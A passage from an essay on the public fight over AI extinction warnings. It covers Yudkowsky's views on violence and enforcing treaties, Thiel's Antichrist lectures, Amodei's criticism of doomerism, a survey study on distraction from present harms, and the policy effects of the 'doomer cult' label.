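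Yudkowsky mostly argues that violence wouldn't work. Some people will find this unsettling, because it leaves open what he would say if violence did work. He does say he wants Altman to live without fear of "fire in the night". He says he concentrates on the practical argument because it also works on people who are unmoved by the moral one. He is partly addressing frightened young people who see themselves as humanity's defenders, and the practical argument may well be the better one for them.

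Yudkowsky's opponents often reply that he has called for violence himself. In 2023 he wrote in *TIME* magazine that governments should be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce a ban. Andreessen's essay that year listed "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" among the cult's demands. Yudkowsky says he never proposed nuclear strikes. He says a conventional missile would be enough, and he regards the taboo on using nuclear weapons first as one of the great achievements of the postwar era. He would still accept some risk of nuclear war. If North Korea built an illegal data centre and diplomacy failed, he would have the great powers bomb it, although he doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons. Many readers will find this alarming, but they can reject it as foreign policy without deciding whether he leads a cult.

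Yudkowsky complains that some accelerationists taunt people like him by saying that anyone who truly believed AI would cause extinction would turn to violence, though he calls this a matter of "bad apples and not a bad barrel". If a vulnerable person believed the taunt, it could do the same harm that Andreessen attributes to the warnings.

### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, also attacks people who want to restrain AI, but he is a Christian and uses religious language in earnest. In June 2025 he discussed the Antichrist with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, by Woodhouse, says that Thiel blames doomsayers for decades of technological stagnation and thinks they secretly or openly want an authoritarian world government. Woodhouse is hostile to Thiel, but Thiel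 said much the same in lectures on the Antichrist that he gave in San Francisco that autumn, which were meant to be private. *The Washington Post* obtained recordings, in which he says that the Antichrist of this century is "a luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.

Thiel's reasoning draws on Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, which was also Darby's source for the Rapture. Paul warns that sudden destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety", and Thiel takes these words as the Antichrist's slogan. In his view, someone who wanted to rule the world could talk constantly about nuclear war, climate change and AI, then offer a world government as the only protection. Thiel doesn't say that such catastrophes are impossible, but he is more afraid of a world government.

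Thiel and Andreessen use religion in nearly opposite ways. Andreessen says the doomers are wrong because they resemble people who believe in the end times, while Thiel takes the end times seriously and thinks the doomers are on the wrong side. Douthat asked Thiel whether the Antichrist might find the surveillance technology Thiel has invested in useful.

The theological dispute reflects a practical disagreement about whether stopping superintelligence would require a global tyranny. Andreessen thinks it would, because AI is only mathematics and code and will soon be everywhere, "like air", so enforcing a ban would take a world government that watched every computer. Yudkowsky answers that some people in the 1940s and 1950s expected that only a world dictatorship could stop nuclear weapons from spreading to every country. Inspections and treaties then slowed the spread considerably, and the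 United States and the Soviet Union cooperated even though they hated each other.

As long as the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, inspectors can track the chips more or less as they track equipment for enriching uranium. If someone learns to build a superintelligence on ordinary computers, Yudkowsky's treaty won't be enough, and Andreessen will be right about what a ban would take.

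### Amodei's warning to his own side

Dario Amodei thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, but in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* he advises readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks. When worry about AI was at its height in 2023 and 2024, he writes, some of the least sensible people got the most attention. They used language that reminded others of religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He believes this provoked a backlash and made AI safety a partisan issue, just as the real danger was getting closer.

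Andreessen wants the warnings to have less influence, whereas Amodei wants them to have more and thinks the people who preach them are getting in the way. That view is convenient for him, since many of those people would like his company to stop work. But he had been just as hard on his own profession in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he complained about AI company leaders and people warning about risk who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.

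Despite his sober tone, Amodei has been accused of spreading fear for profit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which would make Amodei a bootlegger in Andreessen's terms.

### Advertising and distraction

Andreessen's remark about claiming credit for the sin resembles an argument made on the left. Becker, Bender and Hanna, who have little else in common with him, also think talk of doom helps to sell AI.

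Some AI companies have probably benefited from fear of their product, but the wish to sell AI doesn't easily explain talk of doom in general. Andreessen invests in AI, so he should have welcomed such talk if it helped sales, yet he wrote a very long essay against it. He could answer that fear helps the big companies at the expense of the start-ups he backs. But Altman runs one of the biggest, and after the attack he published a blog post calling for people to tone down their rhetoric against AI, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026). A company may like customers to think its product is immensely powerful without wanting them to think it will kill them.

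Critics on the left also say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in a paper published in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the results. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present effects on society, and others read about its benefits. Afterwards they all said how much various risks worried them.

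The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about present harms, as they would have if the critics were right. Overall, people were also much more worried about present harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, in which the public has a fixed amount of worry and fear of extinction uses it up. But people answering a survey can worry about everything at once, while a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon, an editor with one front page or a foundation with one grant has to choose a topic. Talk of extinction could distract these institutions even if it never distracted the public, and showing headlines to volunteers can't detect that. The experiments also measured opinions soon after a brief exposure, so they can't show what years of such headlines do. And they don't bear on the advertising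 charge, since people can worry about discrimination and still overestimate what a chatbot can do.

### What the label has achieved

It is harder to say whether calling people a cult changes anybody's mind about AI. The nearest comparison is probably Carpenter's work on autonomous weapons. She found that the label "killer robots" made no difference to public opinion, though she thought it did affect media coverage. "Doomer cult" may have a similar effect. Newspapers certainly repeated it, and a reader who already distrusts Silicon Valley may remember it. The comparison isn't exact, because "killer robots" describes the weapons rather than the people who object to them.

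Andreessen at first got little of the policy he wanted. Less than five months after his essay, Biden signed the order that made leading developers share their safety test results. Policy then shifted in Andreessen's favor for a while. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a major AI safety bill in September 2024 after heavy lobbying by technology companies and investors, and Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025. It would be rash to credit the cult label for these decisions. Newsom said he objected because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Trump had promised during his campaign to cancel the order, and many companies and investors had money at stake. Amodei's theory that the doomers' own language caused the backlash has the same weakness, because these other causes would have been at work whatever language the doomers had used.

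Andreessen's firm, a16z, also uses a more respectable argument when it writes about policymakers. It says that advocacy groups use "doomsday scenarios to help shape legislation" while their financial backers profit from holding back competitors. This is the bootlegger charge again, and a legislator can investigate it by asking who pays whom but can do little with the claim that somebody belongs to a cult.

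The cult label hasn't stopped politicians from talking to Yudkowsky. Senator Bernie Sanders spoke with him on film in 2026. Yudkowsky also describes being asked about a proposed national ban on new data centres. He replied that a superintelligence could kill you just as easily from a data centre in another country, and the proposal's supporters later added restrictions on exporting chips. He says only that his words "plausibly" had an effect, and that he was amazed.

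Much of the opposition to AI has nothing to do with extinction. Fortune (2026), writing about the attack on Altman's home, traced the wider resistance through academics' open letters, reports of threatened jobs and the Hollywood writers' strike over their contracts. In a chapter of his essay on people who worry about their jobs, Andreessen accuses them of bad economics, not of belonging to a cult.
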